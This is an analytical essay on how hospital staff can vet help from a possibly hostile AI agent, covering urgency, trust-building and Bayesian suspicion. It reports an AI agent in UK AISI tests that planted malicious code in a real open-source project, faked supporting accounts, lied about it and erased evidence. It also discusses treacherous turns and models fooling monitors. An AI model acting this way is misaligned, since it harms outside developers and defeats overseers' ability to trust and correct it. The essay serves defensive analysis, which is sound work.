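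The researchers also varied what came with the AI's verdict. Some people saw no explanation, some saw highlighted words, and the rest read a justification written by ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT which verdict to justify, and it could have justified the opposite one just as readily.

Time pressure made people worse at using advice, though the drop was clear only in the group that read ChatGPT's justifications. Under the time limit, these people were less likely to accept advice that would have corrected a mistake and less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Losing money for mistakes had inconsistent effects, and in some groups it also made people worse at resisting bad advice. The researchers tested many combinations and did not adjust the reported p-values for that, so the exact pattern may not replicate.

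People also hurried more than they had to. They averaged about 30 seconds per review without a time limit, but 20 seconds with a 30-second limit. If engineers react to a deadline in the same way, even a real and fairly generous one will shorten their review more than necessary.

### Cadets and civilians

Military officers often have to judge quickly whether to believe a machine's output. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Everyone had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

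On the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill in practice rounds. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, in about 45% of trials.

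The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to whether their adviser had been thoroughly tested. They changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% of those from one still in testing. The public changed theirs after about 11.7% and 11.4%, respectively. Relying more on a well-tested adviser would help the hospitals if someone independent had tested the agent, but would do harm if the only evidence of testing came from the agent itself.

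Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but their experiment cannot confirm it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time people had become more familiar with AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the public's 52%, and people who recognise the aircraft need advice less. Every scored round had a time limit, so the comparison shows which group made fewer mistakes in a hurry, but not whether hurrying caused the mistakes.

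### What hurry would do to the hospitals' review

The experiments suggest that hurry could weaken a review by anywhere from zero to 18 percentage points. When hurried, the puzzle-solvers who saw the AI's answer at once rejected 41% of faulty advice instead of 59%. If the hospitals' review weakened by the same amount, it would catch 72% of harmful patches instead of 90%, and its value to suspicious staff would fall from 44 units to 8. Review would still narrowly be their best policy, but if it caught less than 68%, they would do better to refuse the patch. Among the pathologists, the countdown made no difference to how often bad advice overturned a right answer. If hurry had no effect on the hospitals' review either, the review would still be worth 44 units.

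An average can hide large differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed a lot of faulty advice in the first ten minutes mostly kept doing so in the next ten. Personality questionnaires predicted this only weakly, if at all. The hospitals could therefore learn more by planting faulty patches in a rehearsal and seeing who catches them than by asking staff how careful they are.

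Experience seems to protect people to some extent. The pathologists reported their experience in four bands, mostly about five years wide, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each higher band, roughly as much as the countdown raised it. But experienced people may also ignore good advice, and the cadets did so about as often as the public did. Expertise helps least with unfamiliar work. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review for NASA, points out that emergencies make pilots carry out procedures they rarely practise, often with a heavy workload and ambiguous instruments, and that stress can impair even skilled people. Klein's fire commanders decided well at speed because they had seen many similar fires, but an engineer may have read hundreds of patches without ever having read one from an AI that might be hostile.

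It is less clear how far results from tasks that last seconds apply to a crisis that lasts hours or days. Nobody can count the cells in an image in ten seconds, so people can rely only on the AI or on a first impression. The hospital staff have an hour, which is enough time to run a test or phone an outsider. If they skip those checks, it will be because they chose to or because nobody was responsible for doing them. The alien puzzles are a closer comparison, because people had time to work through the rules and could ignore the timer. They still cut the time they spent nearly in half.

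Working in an organisation may help people keep checking when time is short. During the PHP emergency, OVHcloud had to protect millions of websites quickly, but by its own account it still ran its tests and had people review the fixes. This is only one company's example, but it shows that a team can keep checking under real pressure. A long crisis also exhausts people, and none of these experiments on AI advice tested exhaustion. A night without sleep may impair judgement more than a countdown does.

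None of the advisers in these experiments was trying to deceive anyone. The pathologists' AI made mistakes mostly on images unlike those it had learned from. In the puzzle and aircraft experiments, the researchers spread the errors at random, so people had a fair chance of meeting them where they were easy to spot. A hostile AI could put its errors in the parts of the code that are hardest to check. ChatGPT came closest to a dishonest adviser in the hotel experiment, because it argued for whatever verdict the researchers gave it. People who read its explanations were more accurate overall than the other groups, but they were the only group whose use of advice clearly got worse under the time limit. The researchers set that limit, whereas a hostile AI could choose the deadline as well as the argument.

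## How an adversary creates or exploits urgency

An AI that wants hospital staff to skip their checks can invent a deadline, cause a real emergency, exploit an emergency that someone else caused, or keep quiet about a real problem until hardly any time is left. The deadline is real in the last three cases, but in all four the staff would see crashing servers, an offered patch and an hour to decide.

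### Which deadlines a fact-check can expose

An invented deadline is the easiest to expose because it rests on a false claim. If the agent says the fault will reach the backups within the hour, engineers can disprove this by finding that the backups are on a separate network. Online shops also use invented deadlines. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) examined about 11,000 shopping websites for designs that push people into buying. Of the 361 sites with countdown timers, 140 had deceptive ones, where the offer stayed open after the time ran out or the clock started again. Hospital staff may not be able to safely test a deadline by waiting for it to pass, as a shopper can.

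When an adversary causes a real emergency, checking the deadline only confirms that it is real. In May 2017, attackers used the WannaCry ransomware to lock files on computers around the world and demand $300 for each machine. They doubled the price after three days and used a countdown to threaten that the files would be lost after seven. England's National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Anyone who checked would have found that the files were locked, but paying was an unreliable remedy because the attackers had no dependable way to tell who had paid. The hospitals' agent could likewise have planted the fault before staff cut it off. Staff would have to trace the cause of the crashes to discover this, which could easily take more than an hour.

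An adversary can also exploit an emergency it did not cause. The deadline is then real, and an investigation into the cause will clear the adversary. Staff can detect the threat only by checking who is offering the fix and what the fix does.

Holding back information is the hardest tactic to prove. Suppose the agent notices on Monday that a disk is filling up but doesn't tell the staff until Thursday, an hour before the disk is full. Its report is true, and its activity records may show when it first read the disk's status, but not whether it kept quiet on purpose, since people also report faults late when they hope to fix them first. The hospitals can make this easier to judge by requiring the agent, in normal times, to report every fault as soon as it finds one, so that a late report breaks a rule whatever the reason for it.

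| What the adversary does | Is the deadline real? | What staff still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a deadline | No | Whether the AI lied or made a mistake |
| Causes a real emergency | Yes | Who caused it |
| Exploits an emergency that others caused | Yes | Who is offering the fix, and what it does |
| Holds back information | Yes | When the AI first knew |

Confirming that a deadline is real therefore doesn't provide evidence that the help is safe. It may even increase the risk, because staff who believe that delay is harmful have less reason to review the patch, as the earlier calculation showed.

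### What research on fraud has found

Fraudsters often use urgency, and advice on avoiding fraud nearly always warns about it. But researchers have had trouble showing how much it helps fraud succeed, partly because sending people an urgent message is not the same as hurrying them.

There is reasonable evidence that hurry makes people worse at spotting fakes. In *Email Fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) had 224 people judge whether emails were legitimate, and those asked to answer faster made more mistakes. But the researchers imposed the time pressure themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a fraudster can create the same hurry by writing "urgent" in the subject line.

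Workplace studies are closer to real fraud but cannot easily separate the effect of urgency from that of everything else in a message. In *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (2018), Williams, Hinds and Joinson analysed nine fake phishing emails that an organisation had sent to about 62,000 employees. They rated each email for its appeals to urgency and authority, and found that appeals to authority made people more likely to click. Nine emails are too few to draw much of a conclusion about urgency, because they also differed in subject and supposed sender.

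The number of people who click on a phishing email can depend heavily on its topic, and the topic need not be urgent. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link to update their email password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. The study tested training rather than urgency, so it doesn't show how adding a deadline would have affected either result.

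In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz isolated the effect of urgent wording by offering people a costly data-protection service and varying how the offer appeared. Telling people they must act now made them no more likely to accept. Hiding important information and asking confusingly worded questions worked much better.

These results suggest that urgent wording has less effect than the standard advice implies, at least when people have no other reason to hurry. This may be because many people now recognise such wording as a sign of fraud, so it deters some while rushing others. But none of these studies put people in a real crisis. Staff whose servers are crashing are already under time pressure, so the earlier puzzle experiment with a timer is probably a better guide to their behaviour. An adversary may therefore gain more by acting during a real emergency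 than by inventing one.

### Fake repairs for the CrowdStrike outage

Criminals exploited an emergency in July 2024. On the 19th, a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction. Someone had to restart each of them in a special mode and delete one file. Administrators with thousands of crashed computers badly wanted a program that would do this for them.

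Fake fixes appeared the same day. CrowdStrike warned of a file that posed as a quick fix and gave criminals remote control of any computer that ran it. Its Spanish instructions suggested that the criminals were targeting customers in Latin America. A few days later, the company found a document that copied Microsoft's recovery advice and installed a program that stole passwords. Handala, a hacking group that attacks Israeli targets, sent organisations there a supposed repair that destroyed their data.

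The people behind these offers didn't need to invent a deadline, because the outage was real and on the news. The emergency also made the offers believable. An emailed repair file normally looks odd, but on 19 July administrators were waiting for one. Microsoft released a real recovery tool the next day, so even a careful person who had heard about "the new tool" could have opened the wrong file. The public warnings give far more detail about the fake repairs than about their victims, so it is unclear how many people were fooled.

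Checking the source would have exposed all of these fakes, since none came from CrowdStrike or Microsoft. But checking the source can't help the hospital staff against their own agent.

### Invented supporters in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

In July 2026 an AI agent pressured software developers during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated company networks, where each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

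One agent ran on Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic sells to selected customers for cybersecurity work. After failing to solve the task by permitted means, the agent searched online for anything connected with the test network. It found a public software project and wrongly concluded that a machine in the network installed the project's updates. It reasoned that if it could add malicious code to the project, the machine would install it. The project's developers had nothing to do with AISI or the test.

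The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent kept trying for 34 hours. It offered the project a code change that fixed a real bug but hid malicious code. A maintainer who tested only whether the bug was gone would have found nothing wrong. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered the record of its changes to remove the evidence. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the agent called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to put malicious code back in.

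The agent also invented supporters. Using a second account, it posed as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. It then used its first account to thank the second for its independent verification. It also wrote to the developers under other false names, urging them to approve the change.

AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that tested Mythos 5. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that most were part of one agent's campaign. The Hacker News cautions against using the totals to compare the two models, because AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions.

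People and ordinary precautions stopped the attack. The project's maintainer refused the change. One person who suspected a file from the agent opened it in an isolated environment and then warned the maintainer. The agent briefly explored that environment. The project's hosting site also held back automatic processing of the change because it came from a newcomer. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, and staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

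The published accounts do not describe any time pressure, such as a deadline or a warning that something would go wrong if the developers waited. The agent did pay attention to timing. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* says it spaced out its endorsements so they would look independent, and The Hacker News says it worked out when a developer was likely to be online. The agent relied on apparent agreement, whereas the people who pressed the maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, also complained that he was too slow.

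The incident is therefore evidence about social pressure more than urgency. It also shows the value of time, because the developers had no emergency and the change could sit in public for hours while a stranger looked at it. If the hospital staff had kept to their agent's one-hour deadline, an outsider would have had little chance to notice anything.

AISI stressed that it had seen only a few events under unusual conditions and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. Some agents had faulty instructions that ruled out the intended solution and made the task nearly impossible, but agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and AISI thought it did so to complete its task. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI didn't yet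 know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

### Replaying the attack

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) examined why the agent had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in an accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the model from just before it offered the malicious change, this time in a simulation with no internet access. A long-running agent works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

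With as many as 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, with only about four additions, it said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the task. Five other models also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

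This limits how well people can vet an AI's help by questioning the AI. The hospital staff could ask the agent whether its patch might hurt patients and get a truthful answer, but they still wouldn't know how the agent would behave once it was back at work, so they would learn more by examining the patch.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that an AI was playing the maintainer because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, but human developers who use such tools keep these files too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, which the models used only to support the idea that the target was simulated. They called this motivated reasoning and warned that it makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the excuse.

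The researchers then built 100 other simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was more general. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a correct statement that the results it was getting were fabricated.

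Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day. It called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", as quoted in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express).

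Both organisations found that newer Anthropic models attacked much less, but they differ on the reason. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. AISI's caution seems right, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in a real hospital emergency that doesn't look like a test.

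AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened the agents' internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Testing the deadline

The most direct defence against manufactured urgency is to confirm the deadline through a source the AI cannot influence. The hospital's engineers could phone the backup system's supplier, using the number in the contract rather than one the agent provides. They could also read the system's own records, if the agent never had permission to change them.

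Staff need to be strict about what counts as independent confirmation. In the AISI incident, one agent controlled both the account that offered the code and the account that vouched for it. A second AI may not be independent either. The Hacker News reports that another Mythos 5 agent left login details in public and that agents in three other runs found and used them, although AISI had started each run separately.

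Checking whether a deadline is real exposes only invented deadlines, and it can take up much of the hour. It may also make people trust the agent too much. An engineer who finds that the agent was right about the backups will probably be more inclined to believe it about the patch, but an agent that caused the fault would also be right about the backups. One person should therefore check the deadline while others review the patch, and the reviewers should not treat a real deadline as evidence that the patch is safe.

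Staff can also ask what happens if they do nothing for an hour. They should first ask their own engineers and nurses, who can say which patients would be affected and whether anything would be permanently lost. Then they can ask the agent exactly what will fail and when. If it says a certain database will stop at 10:15, they can watch the database. A wrong prediction is a reason to trust the agent less, but a correct one proves little, since an agent that planted the fault would know when it was due.

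Staff who keep asking this question can end up waiting too long. One more hour usually seems minor compared with the damage a harmful patch could do, but the hours add up, so staff should decide at the start how long they can wait in total. Sometimes even an hour's delay would be a disaster, as with the overheating reactor. Asking the question doesn't resolve such an emergency, but it helps the operators recognize that they are in one.

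A third defence is to treat a demand to skip checks as evidence against the offer. Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that the patch hides harm, and suppose 60% of harmful offers and 15% of honest ones come with such a demand. Out of 100 offers, 12 harmful ones (60% of 20) and 12 honest ones (15% of 80) would include the demand, so the chance of harm given a demand is 50%. Under the earlier model, staff should then refuse the patch, because review is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is no more than 44%.

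A demand to skip checks is weaker evidence of bad intent when everyone is in a hurry. If 45% of honest suppliers would also make it in a crisis this bad, the chance of harm rises only to 25%, and review remains the best policy. Staff can get better evidence by checking whether the supplier wants secrecy as well as speed. An honest supplier may well want them to move fast, but has little reason to object if they spend five minutes asking an outsider to look at the code.

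An agent that knows this rule can avoid making the demand. On the first set of figures, staff who took its patience as a good sign would lower their estimate of harm from 20% to about 11%, close to the 9% at which installing the patch unread starts to look better than refusing it. They should therefore count a demand to skip checks against the agent but give it no credit for patience. The Mythos 5 agent did not need to ask the maintainer to skip the review, because it had supplied a favourable one itself. The hospitals should count only reviews by people they chose themselves and can reach without going through the agent.

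## Whether useful early help shows good faith

Suppose the hospital staff think there is a 20% chance that their agent is hostile. Over the next month it sends ten small fixes through the text channel, and engineers check each one and find it sound. The staff will probably trust the agent more, but whether they should depends on what a hostile AI would have sent. If it would have sent the same ten fixes, the staff have learned that the agent is competent but nothing about its aims.

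### How far ten sound fixes should lower suspicion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. Let h be the chance, before any fixes arrive, that the AI is hostile. Let q be the chance that a hostile AI makes each fix sound, and g the chance that a harmless one does. After n sound fixes in a row, the chance that the AI is hostile is:

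hqⁿ ÷ (hqⁿ + (1 − h)gⁿ)

Suppose first that a harmless AI never makes a mistake, so g is 1. If a hostile AI makes each fix sound with probability 0.7, it will make ten sound fixes in a row only 2.8% of the time, so seeing ten lowers the chance that the AI is hostile from 20% to about 0.7%. If the probability is 0.99, a hostile AI will make ten in a row 90% of the time, and seeing them lowers the chance only to about 18%.

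| Chance that a hostile AI makes each fix sound | Chance of hostility after 10 sound fixes | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7% | Almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 18% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 20% | 18% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The record is evidence of good faith only to the extent that a hostile AI would have behaved differently. If q is 0.99, a record of a hundred fixes, or about two years of weekly patches, brings the chance of hostility down to 8%. That is just under the 9% threshold below which staff in the earlier calculation preferred installing a patch unread to refusing it. If q is 0.999, the chance is still twice that threshold. The staff have no way to measure q, and nobody knows enough about hostile AIs to say which of the two values is more accurate.

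A perfect record can be evidence of hostility. Suppose a harmless AI gets 95% of its fixes right, while a hostile one trying to impress the staff gets 99% right. If the chance of hostility was initially 20%, ten correct fixes in a row raise it to 27%.

Hostile AIs may also differ in patience. Suppose half of them would sabotage 30% of small fixes, and the other half would sabotage none until they could do serious damage. Ten sound fixes almost rule out the impatient half, which brings the chance of hostility down to about 11%. It stays there however many more sound fixes arrive, because a harmless AI and a patient hostile one would both keep supplying them.

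### Sobel's friends and enemies

How patient a hostile AI would be depends on what it could gain by waiting. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses the same choice for human advisers. An adviser repeatedly reports a fact to a decision-maker, who acts on the report and then learns whether it was true. The adviser is either a friend, who wants the decision-maker to succeed, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and some decisions matter more than others. A single lie exposes an enemy, and the decision-maker ignores all later reports, so an enemy can exploit its reputation only once.

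An enemy tells the truth while the stakes are low and deceives when they are high enough. Suppose a hostile agent would gain 10 units by sabotaging a routine patch today. If it sends sound patches instead, it gives 20 units' worth of help to people it opposes, but has a 50% chance of still having their trust when a major outage comes. Sabotage would then gain it 1,000 units. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 20, or 480 units, which is more than the 10 it would gain today, so it waits. Once the outage arrives, it has no reason to keep waiting unless it expects an even better chance. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applied the idea to politics, where an enemy also has an incentive to behave like a friend "until someone cashes in".

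An enemy may give honest advice while the stakes are low so that it will be trusted when they are high. Decision-makers who understand this become wary as the stakes rise, however good the adviser's record is. Enemies then gain less by waiting, so some do better by lying early. If everyone reasons perfectly, enemies sometimes lie at low stakes and sometimes wait, so an honest record is still some evidence of good faith.

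Real people are less wary. Between 2007 and 2019, students in Paris played a version of this game for money. Each receiver got 20 messages from one sender, and the fifth mattered five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were students who profited by misleading the receiver. About 28% of those students told the truth four times and lied on the fifth, twice as many as the theory predicts, and they earned more than students who lied sooner. Among receivers who had heard four true messages, 57% never became more cautious, even for the fifth, and 24% became more cautious only for the fifth. After four true messages, a receiver was slightly more likely to be facing a student about to lie than the honest computer.

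Telling the receivers what the senders wanted made little difference the first two times they played. The receivers learned something from playing more, but the hospitals may face only one such crisis.

Sobel's decision-maker always finds out whether a report was true, but hospital staff often won't. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose own information is sometimes wrong, such as financial gurus. Because honest advisers also make mistakes, a dishonest one can mislead the public repeatedly without anyone ever being sure that it was deliberate. Suppose 5% of a harmless AI's patches fail, against 10% of a hostile one's. A single failure then raises the chance that the AI is hostile from 20% to 33%, which is grounds for concern but far from proof. An AI can exploit this doubt, as the agent in the 2026 AISI tests did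 when it hid malicious code in a change it offered and then called it an honest mistake.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that behaves much like Sobel's enemy. It cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it becomes more capable. Once it is strong enough, it turns against people without warning, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Its developers would have seen years of evidence that smarter systems are safer, followed by excellent results in a sandbox. Their data would be accurate, but all of it would come from when the AI had good reason to cooperate.

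Sobel's enemy waits for a decision that matters enough before deceiving people, who lose once and can then ignore it. Bostrom's AI waits until nobody can stop it, so people may never get to use what they have learned.

The treacherous turn doesn't require the AI to have been pretending. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving good answers and making money, until it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Investigators looking for a hidden plan in those years would have found nothing, because the AI hadn't thought of one.

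In another variant, the AI malfunctions in a way that leads its developers to shut it down and draw a reassuring but false lesson. They then place too much trust in its successor, which has similar goals. The hospital staff should therefore be wary of trusting a replacement agent because of what they think they learned from the old one.

By Bayes' rule, good behaviour should lower suspicion of an AI even though it may always be a pretence, because it helps to rule out careless and impatient AIs. But suspicion should never fall below the original chance that the AI is both hostile and able to keep up the pretence. That chance is tiny for a simple system that can't plan ahead or tell what is at stake, so its record deserves nearly full credit. The same record deserves less credit when it comes from a system that plans well.

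### How a helpful contributor took over xz

The attack on xz, a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux, shows how someone can build trust over years to abuse it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs the attack from public emails and code. Lasse Collin maintained xz alone and without pay. On 29 October 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless patch. More followed, and the early ones still look sound.

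In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Tan's patches, though Collin had already accepted four. Another stranger, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then asked why Collin didn't hand over part of the work. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data. Most people who have studied the case think the complainers were fake. By the end of December 2022, Tan could add code to xz directly.

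Over the next year, Tan arranged to receive reports from an automated service that tested xz for bugs, then had those tests run without a feature that the backdoor would later use. In February 2024, Tan hid the backdoor in files that looked like test data and released a version of xz that installed it. On some major versions of Linux, it would have let the attacker run any command on a server without logging in. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in late March while investigating a performance problem. By then, the backdoor had reached only test versions of Linux and a few fast-moving releases. Freund said the discovery had required "a lot of coincidences", according to CyberScoop's *Supply chain attack sends shockwaves through open-source community*.

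Sobel's model may also explain the timing of the backdoor, since an enemy has reason to exploit the trust it has earned when its chance is about to disappear, as well as when the stakes are high. In early 2024, developers of another Linux component were discussing a change that would have made the backdoor useless, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont suspects that Tan hurried because of it.

Collin could hardly have detected the plan from the early patches, because anyone who wanted control of xz would have sent good ones. The patches did prove that Tan could program. *Signaling Games* (2007), a later survey by Sobel, gives the example of a pianist, who can prove a certain level of skill by playing but can't prove that they are no better than that, since a good pianist can play badly on purpose. Similarly, contributors can show that they are skilled by sending good patches, but nothing they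 send can show that they lack the skill to hide a backdoor.

It was still reasonable for Collin to accept help. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* points out that trust in free software has almost always proved justified, and that even paid, unstressed maintainers welcome outsiders. If one helper in 10,000 is hostile, and a helper's record reveals nothing about motives, the chance that this helper is hostile remains one in 10,000. Software as widely used as xz attracts attackers, so the figure should be higher there, but probably not nearly as high as one in five. The hospital staff start at one in five because they caught the agent creating accounts without permission. Ten sound fixes from the agent should therefore reassure them much less than ten from an ordinary volunteer.

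### Garbo's true reports

British intelligence earned German trust in the Second World War with reports that were true but almost useless. Under the Double-Cross System, MI5, Britain's security service, took control of German spies in Britain and used them to mislead Germany. Its most successful double agent, Juan Pujol, code-named Garbo, told the Germans that he ran a network of more than two dozen agents, all of whom he and his case officer had invented.

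MI5's *Agent GARBO* explains that the service set out from the start to build enough German confidence to use for military deception. Before the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo wrote that one of his agents had seen a convoy leave the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was accurate and postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late. The Germans replied that his latest reports were "magnificent".

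MI5 used a similar trick for the invasion of Normandy. On 5 June 1944, Garbo told the Germans to expect an urgent message at three the next morning, when he would report that troops were about to leave for France. By then the invasion fleet was already at sea. The German radio operator failed to listen at the agreed time and missed the warning. When the Germans realised this, they thought Garbo more reliable than ever, and he scolded them for their negligence.

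Garbo told perhaps his most important lie three days after the Normandy landings. On 8 June, according to Thames & Hudson's *GARBO, MI5's most extraordinary double agent*, the German High Command approved sending an elite armoured division and the Fifteenth Army to Normandy. Early the next morning, Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept 21 divisions near Calais through July and August, but no attack came there.

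It is hard to say how much of this was due to Garbo's record. Hitler had already thought Calais the likeliest target, and the Allies had invented an army to threaten it. *What's the context* (2014), by British government historians, credits both Garbo and another double agent, Roman Czerniawski, with making the story credible. MI5's account may also be biased because it describes MI5's own success.

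The record may have led the Germans to overlook warning signs too. Garbo took just over two hours to send the message of 9 June. *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes the historian Joshua Levine, who calls this a dangerously long time for any agent to stay on the air. A real spy would have risked being found, yet the Germans went on believing Garbo and awarded him the Iron Cross at the end of July. His main claim was about what the Allies were planning, and plans can change, so the absence of an attack didn't prove that he had lied. Benabou and Laroque's dishonest advisers exploit this kind of uncertainty.

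The Germans might have been harder to fool if they had asked what each report had enabled them to do. Garbo's convoy letter and his D-Day warning were both accurate, but neither helped them stop a landing. Hospital staff can apply the same test to the agent. It deserves more credit for reporting a fault the day before a server fails than for reporting it as the server goes down.

### When early help deserves credit

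Early help can be worth having even from an enemy. Sobel's enemy must give real help while the stakes are low, and whoever accepts it is better off until the betrayal. Some of Tan's work remained useful even after Freund's discovery. Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, went back to xz 5.4.5, which came out when Tan was already making the releases.

The value of early help depends on how much people later lose by trusting the helper. Suppose each of the agent's ten fixes is worth 5 units, for a total of 50, and there is still an 18% chance that the agent is hostile. Suppose also that a hostile agent's next emergency patch has a 90% chance of hiding harm, so the overall chance of hidden harm is about 17%. On the figures used earlier, installing that patch unread is worth about −83 units, which is a bigger loss than the 50 units the staff gained from the fixes. If they review it for four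 hours first, it is worth about 50 units, which brings their total gain to about 100.

Accepting help can also weaken people's own means of checking it. According to Britain's official history of wartime intelligence, Garbo's network gave German intelligence in Spain so much information that it stopped trying to get other spies into Britain. Hospitals with a helpful agent might similarly stop training engineers who understand the servers. And if the agent turns out to be hostile, someone will have to re-examine all its past work. Tan had also contributed to libarchive, another compression library, and CyberScoop reports that a security company found those contributions in at least 180 pieces of device software. Nobody knew at the time whether any of the contributions were harmful.

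Help that requires a sacrifice can distinguish a hostile agent from one that isn't, but only if the hostile agent sacrifices more. The biologist Amotz Zahavi used this idea to explain extravagant animal displays such as the peacock's tail, which a healthy male can sustain more easily than a sick one. The hostile agent must also lose more than it expects to gain from being believed. Suppose an agent can reveal a secret administrator account, and a hostile agent would lose 50 units by doing so while a merely faulty one would lose nothing. If the trust earned is worth 30 units to the hostile agent, only the faulty one will reveal the account, but if it is worth 500, both will.

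Staff often can't tell how much an agent is sacrificing. An agent with five secret accounts gives up little by revealing two, just as the British gave up little by warning of an invasion already under way. But some sacrifices are useful whatever the motive. If the agent hands over the password to a secret account, staff can close it and will be safer even if the agent was only trying to impress them.

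Good behaviour in hidden tests is better evidence of good faith than good behaviour in known tests, because a hostile AI has less reason to behave well when it thinks nobody is checking. Suppose a well-meaning AI's fixes are always sound, while a hostile AI's are sound 99% of the time when it knows about a test and 70% when it doesn't. Ten passes in known tests lower the chance that the AI is hostile from 20% to 18%, but ten in hidden tests lower it to 0.7%. If there is an even chance that the AI can recognise every hidden test, ten passes in those tests lower it only to about 10%. AISI had a similar doubt about the newer Anthropic models, which may have behaved better in its replays because they suspected a test.

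Hiding a test isn't enough if the stakes are low. Sobel's enemy would pass such a test even if it believed the situation was real, because it is waiting for a bigger opportunity. The hospitals could tempt the agent more strongly by leaving a decoy password that seems to open their whole network, and watching whether the agent uses it. But they could hardly stage a convincing opportunity to escape human control altogether, which is what Bostrom's AI would wait for before turning against people.

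### What a good record justifies

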